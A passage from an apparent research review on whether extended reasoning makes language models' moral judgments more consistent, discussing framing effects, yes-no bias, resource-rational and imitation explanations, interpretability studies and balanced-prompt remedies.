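More reasoning doesn't always lead a model away from simple rules. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models who should receive a scarce treatment when one patient's drinking, smoking or other habits may have contributed to the illness. Most people in the original study of kidney transplants gave the kidney to the other patient. The models judged patients responsible for their habits but usually recommended choosing at random. Extended reasoning made most model families hold patients more responsible for what happened to them, but if anything it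 moved the allocations further toward random choice.

The models answered "choose at random" at least as often when they reasoned more, so a researcher can't assume that this answer reflects little effort. Hosseini and colleagues did not vary the stakes, but they found the same general pattern for kidney transplants, lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. A hip replacement rarely decides whether a patient lives, so the models' preference for random choice doesn't seem to depend on a life being at stake.

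*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) scored models' explanations of their judgments in six dilemmas on a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The average scores ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. People's scores vary more, partly with how much they think is at stake. If models switched from rules to harder reasoning in serious cases, their explanations might vary more too. But the score measures the style of an explanation, and a model's explanation could differ from how it reached its verdict.

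The amount of reasoning may also matter less than what the reasoning is about. In an experiment in *Principled Under Pressure*, models either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with a limit of 512 tokens in both cases. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the norm-breaking choice by 35 percentage points more than restating did for Llama 3.1, and by about 8 points more for OLMo 3.

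## Does more reasoning make moral judgments more consistent?

If language models give inconsistent moral judgments because they do too little reasoning, more reasoning should make those judgments more consistent. This is a reasonable expectation for random inconsistency, but less so for framing effects, which longer reasoning can leave unchanged or even enlarge.

### A judgment as a majority vote

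People often seem to base a decision on one or a few samples of what they know, as when someone judges a restaurant by the two meals that come to mind. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) showed that when each sample takes time, making many quick, slightly worse decisions can be the best policy in the long run. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* applies the same idea to estimates, choices and confidence judgments, because exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute.

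Suppose moral judgments work this way too. Someone deciding whether to leave a call and help a roommate thinks of some considerations and chooses the option that most of them favour. Each consideration independently favours helping with probability 0.7. With one consideration, two separate judgments disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. With five, the majority favours helping 84% of the time, and the chance of disagreement falls to 27%. With 25, it is about 3%.

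Stopping after one consideration can still be resource-rational. If helping is the right answer, going from one consideration to three raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. If each consideration takes 1 unit of effort, the two extra ones are worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than about 24 units of effort (2/0.084). Saved effort can therefore easily explain some random inconsistency.

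Now suppose the wording affects which considerations come to mind. Each consideration favours helping with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under the other.

| Considerations | Two answers to the same wording disagree | Gap in approval between wordings | Answers to different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 20 points | 52% |
| 5 | 43% | 37 points | 57% |
| 25 | 26% | 69 points | 74% |

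More thinking makes the answer to each wording more repeatable, but it also makes the answers to the two wordings differ more often. This is because each answer matches the majority for its wording more reliably, and the two majorities are on opposite sides.

The result differs when both wordings favour the same side. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the gap between wordings shrinks from 20 points with one consideration to 15 points with five and 2 points with 25. More reasoning should therefore reduce framing effects in clear cases but can increase them in close ones.

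Each token a language model generates depends on the tokens before it, so the considerations in its reasoning are not independent. If the first consideration determines the next four, all five count as one independent consideration. Longer reasoning may therefore reduce even random inconsistency by less than this calculation suggests.

### The trolley problem again

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded from their trolley and footbridge results that ChatGPT's answers had become more utilitarian as its reasoning improved. Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the reasoning models were o3-mini and o3.

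The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked, for example, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried three variants, with 100 requests for each. One asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the scenario, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model's answer was "yes".

| Dilemma | Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
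|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the trolley problem jumped from 14% to 99%, but the low initial rate was not evidence of a moral objection to pulling the lever. The model said "no" to the original prompt only 17% of the time, and in the other 69% of its replies it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes these non-answers to the request for advice in "Should I". That can't be the whole explanation, because the described version changed only the opening sentence and still got a "yes"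 every time.

The reasoning models were stable on the trolley problem, but so was GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. Its stability may have little to do with morality, because it still said "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The reasoning models answered the footbridge dilemma very differently when the prompt described the scenario than when they received the original prompt. Refusals account for part of this difference, since o3-mini refused 86% of the original requests and none of those that described the scenario. But the share of "yes" among its clear answers also rose, from 14% with the original prompt to at least 71% when the prompt described the scenario. For o3, this share rose from 11% to at least 61%. GPT-4o was more consistent on this dilemma than either reasoning model, answering "no" at least 97% of the time in every version.

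This fits the voting model if most considerations favour pulling the lever under any wording, while those in the footbridge dilemma are more evenly balanced for the reasoning models. But the fit is loose, because these models differ in much more than how long they think, and a refusal is not a vote for either side. A model could also coherently approve of pushing the man under one question and not the other, since asking what is permissible is different from asking what one should do.

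The same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to the same original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. A researcher who tested one model in the first week and another in the second could have mistaken this change for an effect of reasoning.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Switching reasoning on and off in a single model gives a cleaner comparison. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with 100 scenarios and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because verdicts also varied between identical requests in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

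Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. Without reasoning, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. With reasoning, two models went from ten matches to nine, and none improved. The models were already so consistent on these pairs that they had little room to improve, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

Madur's clearest improvement was on ten cases that each had three versions, differing in details such as a person's nationality or age. The number of cases with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for the other two models. These drops are encouraging, but each involves only one or two cases.

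Reasoning also seemed to make the models agree more with each other. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur had picked these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared in any second test. Similarly, when the models reasoned, they disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous.

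The average amount of reasoning per question ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned little below its maximum setting. At the low effort setting, it generated no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests, and when allowed up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. At the maximum setting, it used a median of 656 tokens.

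The next table compares each model's biases without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested. As before, a negative apparent bias means the model leans toward "no". A positive verdict attachment means there is a pull toward affirming that remains when the model answers with letters.

| Model | Apparent bias | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
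| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | +0.42 → +0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.22 → +0.12 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases toward "no". It also halved Luna's tendency to affirm, but an ordinary yes-no test would have missed this because the bias it measures hardly changed. On that test, reasoning increased GPT-5.4 mini's bias toward "yes" from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort.

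In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pull toward the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while the pull toward the word "no" barely changed, from −0.15 to −0.16. However, only 31% of the planned sets of answers were usable at the maximum setting, and Huang collected them about two weeks after the others. Because the effect of answer order in this model also changed over time, some of the difference may not be due to reasoning.

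### Fewer close cases, but the same effect in each

Huang's earlier formula helps explain why reasoning can reduce a bias on average without removing it. Here, m is a model's susceptibility to the answer format, and s is how gradually its answers change with its stance. In one pair of estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m by 59% but reduced s by slightly more, so the size of m/s grew from 1.11 to 1.21.

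On a perfectly balanced dilemma, only this ratio matters. Without reasoning, Haiku would favour the action 25% of the time when "yes" supports it and 75% of the time when "no" does. With reasoning, the figures would be 23% and 77%. The format affected fewer dilemmas with reasoning, because fewer were close enough for the smaller m to matter, but it had at least as much influence on exact ties. The voting model predicts this too, since a larger sample makes answers more decisive without making the two wordings agree.

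On Huang's rating questions, all seven models' ratings varied less across equivalent versions of a question at the highest reasoning setting than without reasoning. After Huang subtracted random variation, the decreases ranged from 12% to 46%. The statistical intervals for the two settings overlapped in every model except Haiku.

The voting model does not predict this improvement. If a rating measures the share of considerations in favour, sampling more considerations leaves a 20-point gap between two wordings unchanged. Reasoning must therefore have done more than enlarge the sample. It may have helped the language models restate differently worded questions in a common form, which would reduce framing effects.

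### General decision biases

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether reasoning also reduces biases in ordinary decisions, giving seven models 30 scenarios about management rather than moral dilemmas. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number or a description in terms of losses. The bias score was the difference between the average answers to the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. Each average used ten answers, which removes much of the random inconsistency.

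Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their bias scores were larger by 0.031 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more reasoning tokens.

Anchoring is the most informative case. If language models stay close to an anchor because they stop adjusting early, as people do in Lieder's model, more reasoning should weaken the effect. But Kraishan found no reliable decrease with more reasoning. All seven models showed anchoring, with an average shift of 0.163, about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale.

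Most of the other biases ran in the opposite direction from the human ones. The framing bias reversed most reliably, with an average score of −0.34. The shortcuts people use to save effort can't easily explain these reversed biases.

The range of reasoning was narrow, though. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every positive limit, and the other two reasoning models often didn't follow the limit. With only five scenarios for each bias, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. The results are evidence against the idea that a few hundred extra tokens generally remove bias, but they don't show what much longer reasoning would do, or how reasoning affects moral judgments in particular.

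### What models write while they reason

A model's written reasoning might show whether it applies a stable moral view. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked three models to reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model then scored how far each step reflected each of five ethical theories. The highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of the answers kept the same one throughout.

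If the models had picked a theory at random for each step, the theory would have changed between steps 80% of the time and stayed constant in fewer than 1% of answers, so their reasoning had some continuity. The scores may also exaggerate the switching. The leading theory in a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, compared with 20 each in an even split, so a modest shift in emphasis could change the leader. One of the four steps also asked the models to consider multiple perspectives, which may have encouraged switching.

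Switching between moral theories isn't necessarily a fault. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models reasoning step by step matched human labels 60.8% of the time when they could use any theory and 53.4% when they had to stick to one. People also draw on more than one theory when they consider both a promise and the harm of keeping it.

However, lines of reasoning that switched theories were less stable when challenged. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of persuasion to challenge 20 consistent and 20 switching lines of reasoning. The models reported changing their judgment in 68% of challenges to consistent reasoning and 88% of challenges to switching reasoning. Almost every appeal to authority worked on both kinds, so most of the difference came from arguments about consequences. The sample is small, and hard dilemmas could cause both the switching and the changed judgments.

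Models also give different kinds of reasons depending on whether they reason before or after choosing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. When the models reasoned first, they cited consequences and duties about equally often (5 percentage points apart). When they chose first and explained afterwards, they cited consequences more often than duties, by 23 points.

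The models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before choosing than when they explained afterwards, scoring 0.79 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Yet they cited consequences more in the later explanations. Reasons given beforehand also better predicted how often a model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that the later explanations may satisfy a request for reasons without reflecting how the model chose. If so, a model could give similar explanations for incompatible verdicts, and a reader could not tell from them what had changed.

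Madur found that reasoning changed a model's stated ethical theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. This is weak evidence that reasoning mainly produces new justifications, because the stated theory also varied between identical requests in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and a choice among six theories has more ways to change than a choice between two verdicts.

Training a model to argue can make it consistent in an unhelpful way. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on its own moral arguments, using rewards the model also supplied. The model became more decisive, but when it heard the same conflict from each side, it still agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. It also accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

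### Is too little computation the cause?

The resource-rational explanation fits random inconsistency best, since o1-mini gave the same answer to the trolley problem almost every time, while GPT-4o's answers were divided. But the benefit of more reasoning depends on the question, because o1-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o on the footbridge dilemma.

A shortage of computation can explain only part of the framing effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about three-quarters of its bias toward "no" when it reasoned, so answering immediately clearly contributed. But the bias wasn't necessarily a sensible way to save effort, because the same model could name a course of action in its own words without any reasoning tokens, and its choices largely agreed with its ratings. A free-text reply is longer than a "no", and the extra words may provide a little more computation, but the model evidently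 didn't need hundreds of tokens of deliberation to express a fairly stable view.

The models may have had enough computation but used it badly. A model that sees only one wording of a question may spend its extra tokens elaborating on that wording instead of considering the question from another side. That would be a different explanation from the resource-rational one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used 656 reasoning tokens at its maximum setting, but its bias toward the word "no" was about as strong as when it used none. To call that resource-rational, one would have to show that the tokens improved its judgments in some other way that was worth more than removing the bias.

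## How could a resource-rational explanation be tested against its rivals?

Anyone who offers a resource-rational explanation has to identify what a shortcut saves. For people, this is mostly time and attention. A language model doesn't get tired or need its time for other things, so a shortcut that explains its inconsistencies has to save something else.

### What counts as a cost for a language model?

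A standard language model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token it generates, whatever the token means. Answering "no" to "Should I stay?" takes as much computation as answering "yes", and a one-word answer about a kidney transplant takes about as much as one about a lost umbrella. The amount of computation per token therefore can't explain why a model generates one answer word rather than another.

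The number of reasoning tokens does vary. Levine and colleagues used output tokens to measure effort because companies charge by the token and each one takes time to generate. They note that counting the underlying arithmetic operations would measure effort more directly. Token counts understate effort because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Users and companies pay for reasoning tokens, but this affects a model's behaviour only if its training discourages long reasoning. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method that does so explicitly. It uses this reward:

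reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × (number of reasoning tokens)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning improves the chance of a right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001. Reasoning that raises the chance from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for about 588 tokens. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 0.054, which offsets the penalty for about 54. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. However, the formula requires a known right answer, which many moral dilemmas lack, and it has no term for the stakes.

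A model can also use resources as part of a larger program that stores information and calls the model repeatedly. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) treats context, storage, model calls and verification as separate resources in such a system. In the roommate example, the program could save some of these resources by not checking for the double "no". To make sure that the answers about leaving and staying agree, it would have to ask both questions, or store the first answer and show it to the model later. But this saving only explains why the answers go unchecked, not why they conflict.

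A model's weights also limit how much it can retain from training. Levine and colleagues include the complexity of storing a rule in their cost term. They also compare post-training to a supply of precedents, because it pairs cases with judgments and the model then matches new cases to the closest one. A crude precedent, such as advising against anything drastic, might need less storage than a policy that gives consistent answers however a question is worded. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that larger models showed less omission bias. But the storage limit is the same for every question, so it can't make a model reason more when more is at stake.

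### Can the explanation fail?

A theorist who can freely choose the utility, the penalty for using resources and the available strategies can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, if a model answers "no" to everything, at least three explanations fit the data. The model may only have the strategies "always yes" and "always no", and "always no" may be the better one. Comparing two wordings may take so much computation that it is sensible to skip the comparison. Or wrongly encouraging someone may do much more harm than wrongly discouraging them, which would make "no" the safer answer.

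Part of this problem remains even when the strategies are known. Suppose 500 more reasoning tokens would raise the chance of a sound answer from 80% to 90%, but the model stops without generating them. If a sound answer is worth V and each token subtracts c from the payoff, stopping is optimal when 0.10V is less than 500c, or V/c is below 5,000. The model's behaviour provides information about this ratio but not about V or c separately, because a low V and a high c would have the same effect. To separate them, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

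Lieder and Griffiths reply to this kind of criticism that they assume optimality to narrow the search for possible mechanisms, not to prove people rational. They accept that people may be only roughly resource-rational. They also judge a mechanism by its average performance across the situations it is adapted to, so a few bad decisions don't refute the theory.

This is a good defence of resource-rational analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't help someone who claims that a particular inconsistency in a model is resource-rational. It is also unclear which situations the average should cover, because a habit that was efficient on a model's training problems could be harmful in conversations about roommates.

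Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, offers a newer defence by analogy with research on gravity. Astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how the planets should move, then looked for the causes of any remaining discrepancies. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, for example, led them to Neptune. Cognitive scientists can similarly calculate the optimal behaviour, look for systematic departures from it, and propose a constraint that would explain them. They then add the constraint to the model and look for new discrepancies.

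This procedure may work better for language models than for people, because researchers can often remove a suspected constraint. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans toward "no" because it has no room to reason, letting it reason should reduce the bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reasoning reduced it from −0.91 to −0.22. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pull toward the word "no" barely changed with reasoning, so the same constraint doesn't explain it. A theorist can always propose another constraint to explain the remaining bias, but that explanation is credible only if it also predicts something new.

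Some versions of the theory fail such tests. Trujillo and colleagues found that a policy of putting in more effort when the stakes are lower could not explain people's judgments.

### Saving effort or copying people who do?

The imitation hypothesis is that models copy people's effort-saving heuristics from text without saving any effort themselves. People have limited time, and their writing about moral problems reflects this. They may settle an argument about a parking space with "rules are rules" but write several pages about whether to turn off a relative's ventilator. A model trained on such text could learn both habits, even if nothing in its training rewarded short reasoning.

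The two hypotheses can predict different points at which a model should stop relying on a rule. In the earlier invented example, virtual bargaining was worth its extra effort at stakes above 16. Suppose a model needs only a hundredth of that extra effort to simulate the same negotiation. A model that weighs its own effort should then switch at 0.16 and bargain in nearly every case, while one that copies people would still switch near 16.

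Hu and Wang discuss an earlier experiment on reasoning tasks such as arithmetic and logic, in which researchers trained models to reproduce the written reasoning of stronger models. The stronger models had learned through rewards for correct answers, and the length of their reasoning correlated with how long people took, at 0.64 on average. The imitators still wrote long chains of reasoning, but their correlation was only 0.34. Copying text therefore seems to transfer some of the human pattern of effort, and rewards for solving problems may add to it. The result may not carry over to moral dilemmas, which rarely have an answer that a program can check.

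Imitation is a more plausible explanation for omission bias, which people share, than for strong yes-no biases, which people mostly lack.

### Hurrying the person and hurrying the model

An experiment could separate imitation from effort-saving by independently varying the time pressure on a person in a story and the model's own reasoning budget. In the earlier example, a man wants to enter his absent neighbour's garden to water some drooping plants. He has either ten seconds or all afternoon to decide, and the model can use up to either 50 or 5,000 reasoning tokens. The table gives invented rates at which the model tells the man to keep out.

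| Man's time to decide | Model's budget | If the model saves effort | If the model imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 50 tokens | 70% | 70% |
| Ten seconds | 5,000 tokens | 40% | 70% |
| All afternoon | 50 tokens | 70% | 40% |
| All afternoon | 5,000 tokens | 40% | 40% |

An effort-saving model should respond to its own budget, while an imitator should respond to the man's hurry. A real model might do both.

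The man's hurry must not change what he ought to do. If he had a whole afternoon, he could phone the neighbour, so both versions of the story should say that the neighbour can't be reached. The software also has to impose the token limit without mentioning it in the prompt. An instruction to "answer quickly" would put time pressure back into the text, which an imitator could respond to.

Researchers also need to check that the limit changes how much the model reasons. In Hu and Wang's arithmetic tasks, the effort setting hardly changed this. When a setting barely changes the amount of reasoning, stable judgments are not evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

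This experiment could miss shortcuts that a model acquired to save effort during training and now uses automatically. Such a model might use them whatever its current budget, just as an imitator would. To detect these shortcuts, researchers could train several copies of a model with different values of γ, the weight on the token penalty in the reward formula. An effort-saving shortcut should be weakest when γ is zero and grow stronger as γ rises. A shortcut learned from human text should appear even when γ is zero.

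### What the rival explanations predict

Effort-saving and imitation also compete with explanations from earlier sections. A model's training objective may favour some answers, the response format may make an answer differ from the model's stance, or the wording may be evidence about the case. The table shows what each explanation predicts when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Higher stakes | Larger reasoning budget | New labels or answer order | New narrator, same events | Fine-tuning |
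|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort-saving | More reasoning and fewer mistakes from rules | Fewer inconsistencies | No change | No change unless the case gets harder | Token penalties strengthen shortcuts |
| Training objective | Change if training linked stakes to verdicts | Could go either way | Shift toward strings that training favoured | Shift toward verdicts that training linked to that style | Biases follow the new data and rewards |
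| Response format | Smaller bias if the case becomes less close | Answers may change more than stance | Answers change but stance doesn't | No change | Practice with balanced formats reduces the bias |
| Wording as evidence | Wording still counts as evidence | Effect remains where the evidence is good | No change | Shift in the direction the evidence supports | Effect changes if the wording becomes a better or worse clue |
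| Imitation | Same shift as in people, even without extra reasoning | Little change | Little change, as in people | Same shift as in people | Shortcuts follow the people who wrote the new text |

No single row fits all the results so far:

- **Stakes:** GPT-4 became more willing to break the triage rule when symptoms were serious, although Wu and colleagues gave it no room to reason. This fits imitation better than effort-saving, but the model may also have simply given more weight to the worse outcomes.
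- **Budget:** Reasoning reduced the largest biases toward "no" in Huang's experiments but increased GPT-5.4 mini's bias toward "yes", so effort-saving explains at most some of them.
- **Labels:** Oh and Demberg reversed nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences by relabelling the options, which favours the response-format and training-objective explanations.
- **Narrator:** In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, point-of-view edits changed 24.3% of verdicts and surface edits changed 7.5%. This could support wording as evidence, but the point-of-view versions also had new answer labels.
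- **Fine-tuning:** Cheung and colleagues found strong biases in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the base model or Centaur, which favours the training-objective explanation.

One change of labels is not enough to identify a format effect. Huang tried thirteen alternatives to the letters "A" and "B", including numerals, symbols and words for "yes" and "no" in four languages. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm appeared in all fifteen fully balanced tests, which combined different labels with different reasoning settings. The effect of answer order was less stable. One Gemini model tended to choose the first option in yes-no questions and the last option with neutral labels.

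### Predicting answers to new dilemmas

Researchers can compare these explanations more strictly by turning each into a formula that gives the probability of every answer. They would estimate each formula's unknown numbers from answers to one set of dilemmas, then keep those numbers fixed and predict the answers to different dilemmas. If they tested a formula only on new answers to the same dilemmas, it could do well just by matching the usual answer to each one.

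A common way to score a formula is to average the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual answer. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a new question 80% of the time. A formula that predicted 70% scores 0.8 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 = −0.53. One that predicted 50% scores −0.69, and one that predicted 99% scores −0.93. The last formula scores worst because it is overconfident, even though it favours the more common answer. Extra parameters improve scores on this test only if they capture a pattern that carries over to new dilemmas.

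To test the effort-saving explanation, researchers could measure in advance how many tokens each method of judging takes and how often it gives the right answer. Levine and colleagues already prompt models either to apply rules or to simulate a negotiation. Suppose negotiation takes 600 more tokens than applying rules and gives the right answer, by the contractualist standard, 30 percentage points more often. Negotiation is then worthwhile when a right answer is worth more than 600/0.30 = 2,000 tokens. Researchers could remove the instructions, vary the stakes, and see whether the model switches methods near that point. If the developers had trained the model with a known penalty per token and a known reward for each level of stakes, researchers would have no free parameters left to fit.

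Such a test requires a way to tell which method a model used. Hu and colleagues had another language model label the strategies in their logic task, and its labels matched human ones on 86 of 100 examples. Moral strategies are probably harder to identify, since someone who mentions a rule may be applying it or explaining a decision made on other grounds. A formula for the opposite of the effort-saving policy, like the one in Trujillo and colleagues' experiment, would also be a useful control. If it predicted the new answers as well as the effort-saving formula did, those predictions would be weak evidence for the resource-rational explanation.

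### Does reading from left to right force biases?

If some biases are mathematically unavoidable, experiments like these may test for the wrong kind of cause. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) use three theorems to argue that any model generating text from left to right will favour early information, respond to irrelevant anchors and depend on the order of its input. They consider these biases resource-rational because removing them exactly would take too much computation.

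The theorems concern attention, the process by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes a given token. Wu, Guo and Yiu assume that attention weights are never negative, that at least one token draws on an earlier one, that no token can draw on later ones, and that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. Standard language models meet these assumptions when they answer moral questions.

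The argument for an early advantage adds up the attention that each position receives. If every token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, the first of four tokens receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 units per layer, while the last receives 0.25. But real models can spread attention unequally, and the general proof doesn't account for later tokens attending more to recent ones. If there are three tokens, and the second and third both attend almost entirely to the second, the second position receives about 2 units and the first about 1, even though the assumptions all hold. In Huang's yes-no questions, every sizeable effect of answer order in a Claude model favoured the last option, although the direction could reverse with other answer labels.

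The first theorem is that reordering some input will change the output. This follows almost directly from the assumption that position matters. A perfectly consistent moral adviser would also satisfy the theorem, because "The patient sued the doctor" should get a different response from "The doctor sued the patient".

The second theorem sets a minimum for how much information an answer carries about an earlier anchor. For a typical model, Wu, Guo and Yiu give a rough estimate of 32 layers × 0.05 average attention × 2 = 3.2 nats, where a nat is a unit of information. A yes-no answer can carry at most ln 2 nats (about 0.69), so this estimate can't apply to a yes-no moral question. Attention to the anchor also doesn't guarantee that the anchor influences the answer. If a model always said "no", its answers would carry no information about the anchor, however much the model attended to it.

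The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, but two options have only two. For a choice between leaving the call and staying on it, averaging over both orders therefore takes one extra run. A defender of a resource-rational explanation would have to show that even this run isn't worthwhile when a lot is at stake.

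Wu, Guo and Yiu asked older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for numerical estimates, such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, but asked them no moral questions. They also predicted that the position of an anchor would shift people's estimates by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they reported a shift of 0.52. But the part of the prediction derived from language models is only about 0.05, and it reaches the predicted range only when multiplied by a scaling constant of 7 to 11 based on earlier research on human anchoring. The match is therefore weak evidence that people and models share a cause.

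### What activity inside a model can add

Two explanations may predict the same answers but different activity inside the model. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, examined the activity inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some questions cited a social rule and asked whether an action was acceptable, while others asked the model to consider the action's effects.

A model's activity at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers. Shi found one direction, a weighted combination of these numbers, that separated the two kinds of question, and another that separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The two directions were almost uncorrelated in all three models, so the difference between rules and consequences was not just a difference in strictness.

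Adding the rule-consequence direction to a model's activity changed its judgments, but removing the direction had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on it. The direction may also partly reflect particular words. On newly written questions, a classifier based on internal activity identified the question type 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword detector. On neutral prompts, the direction had almost no correlation (−0.056) with the style of reasoning the model used on its own.

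Even much clearer representations of rules and consequences would not show that a model chooses between them based on how much computation each requires. The model might distinguish the two ways of thinking and then follow whichever one the question mentions. To test this, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the reasoning budget, neither of which Shi varied. They could use neutral questions and see whether higher stakes move the model's internal activity toward consequences and a smaller budget moves it toward rules. They would then need to change that activity directly and check whether the model's judgment and the length of its reasoning change too.

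*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found separable directions for five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, in 14 base and instruction-tuned models. The directions formed during pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. This result fits the imitation explanation, which requires models to learn moral distinctions from human text, but a model that saves effort could use the same distinctions.

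*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more exploratory audit. The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts and kept one response to each. A tool called Transluce listed active neurons with automatically generated descriptions. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, while some of the most active ones had descriptions that matched the setting, such as levers or rails. In trolley problems, changing the switching mechanism rearranged the most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people involved, but the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

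Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which features a model uses to answer it. If so, incidental words could change a moral judgment by activating different features. But the feature descriptions might mention rails only because the prompt does, and a model might favour pulling the lever because it compares five lives with one. The 5% figure doesn't show that ethics plays a small part, since medical knowledge can be essential to a moral judgment about a patient.

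The audit did not measure whether any of these neurons affected the answers. Dasdan and colleagues propose rewording prompts without changing their moral content, running each prompt more than once, and then altering the relevant neurons to see whether the judgment changes. Researchers could run the same test with small and large reasoning budgets. If rewording affected judgments through the same neurons and had the same effect at every budget, a shortage of reasoning would be an unlikely cause of the inconsistency.

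## How can inconsistent moral judgments be corrected?

Suppose a chatbot says "no" both when asked whether to leave a call and when asked whether to stay on it. If it favours leaving both times but leans toward the word "no", the developer only has to ask in a different way. If it reasons too little about serious cases, new answer labels won't help, but better use of reasoning might. If training taught it to discourage whatever a user proposes, the developer may have to change the model itself. Researchers have tried several such remedies, and some made the inconsistency worse.

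### Asking in balanced forms

When the answer format causes the problem, the developer can have the software ask the question several times, without changing the model. In the roommate example, it would ask about leaving and about staying, each once with the instruction "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Suppose the model rejects leaving in both orders but accepts staying in only one. Three of the four answers favour staying, and the software can report that.

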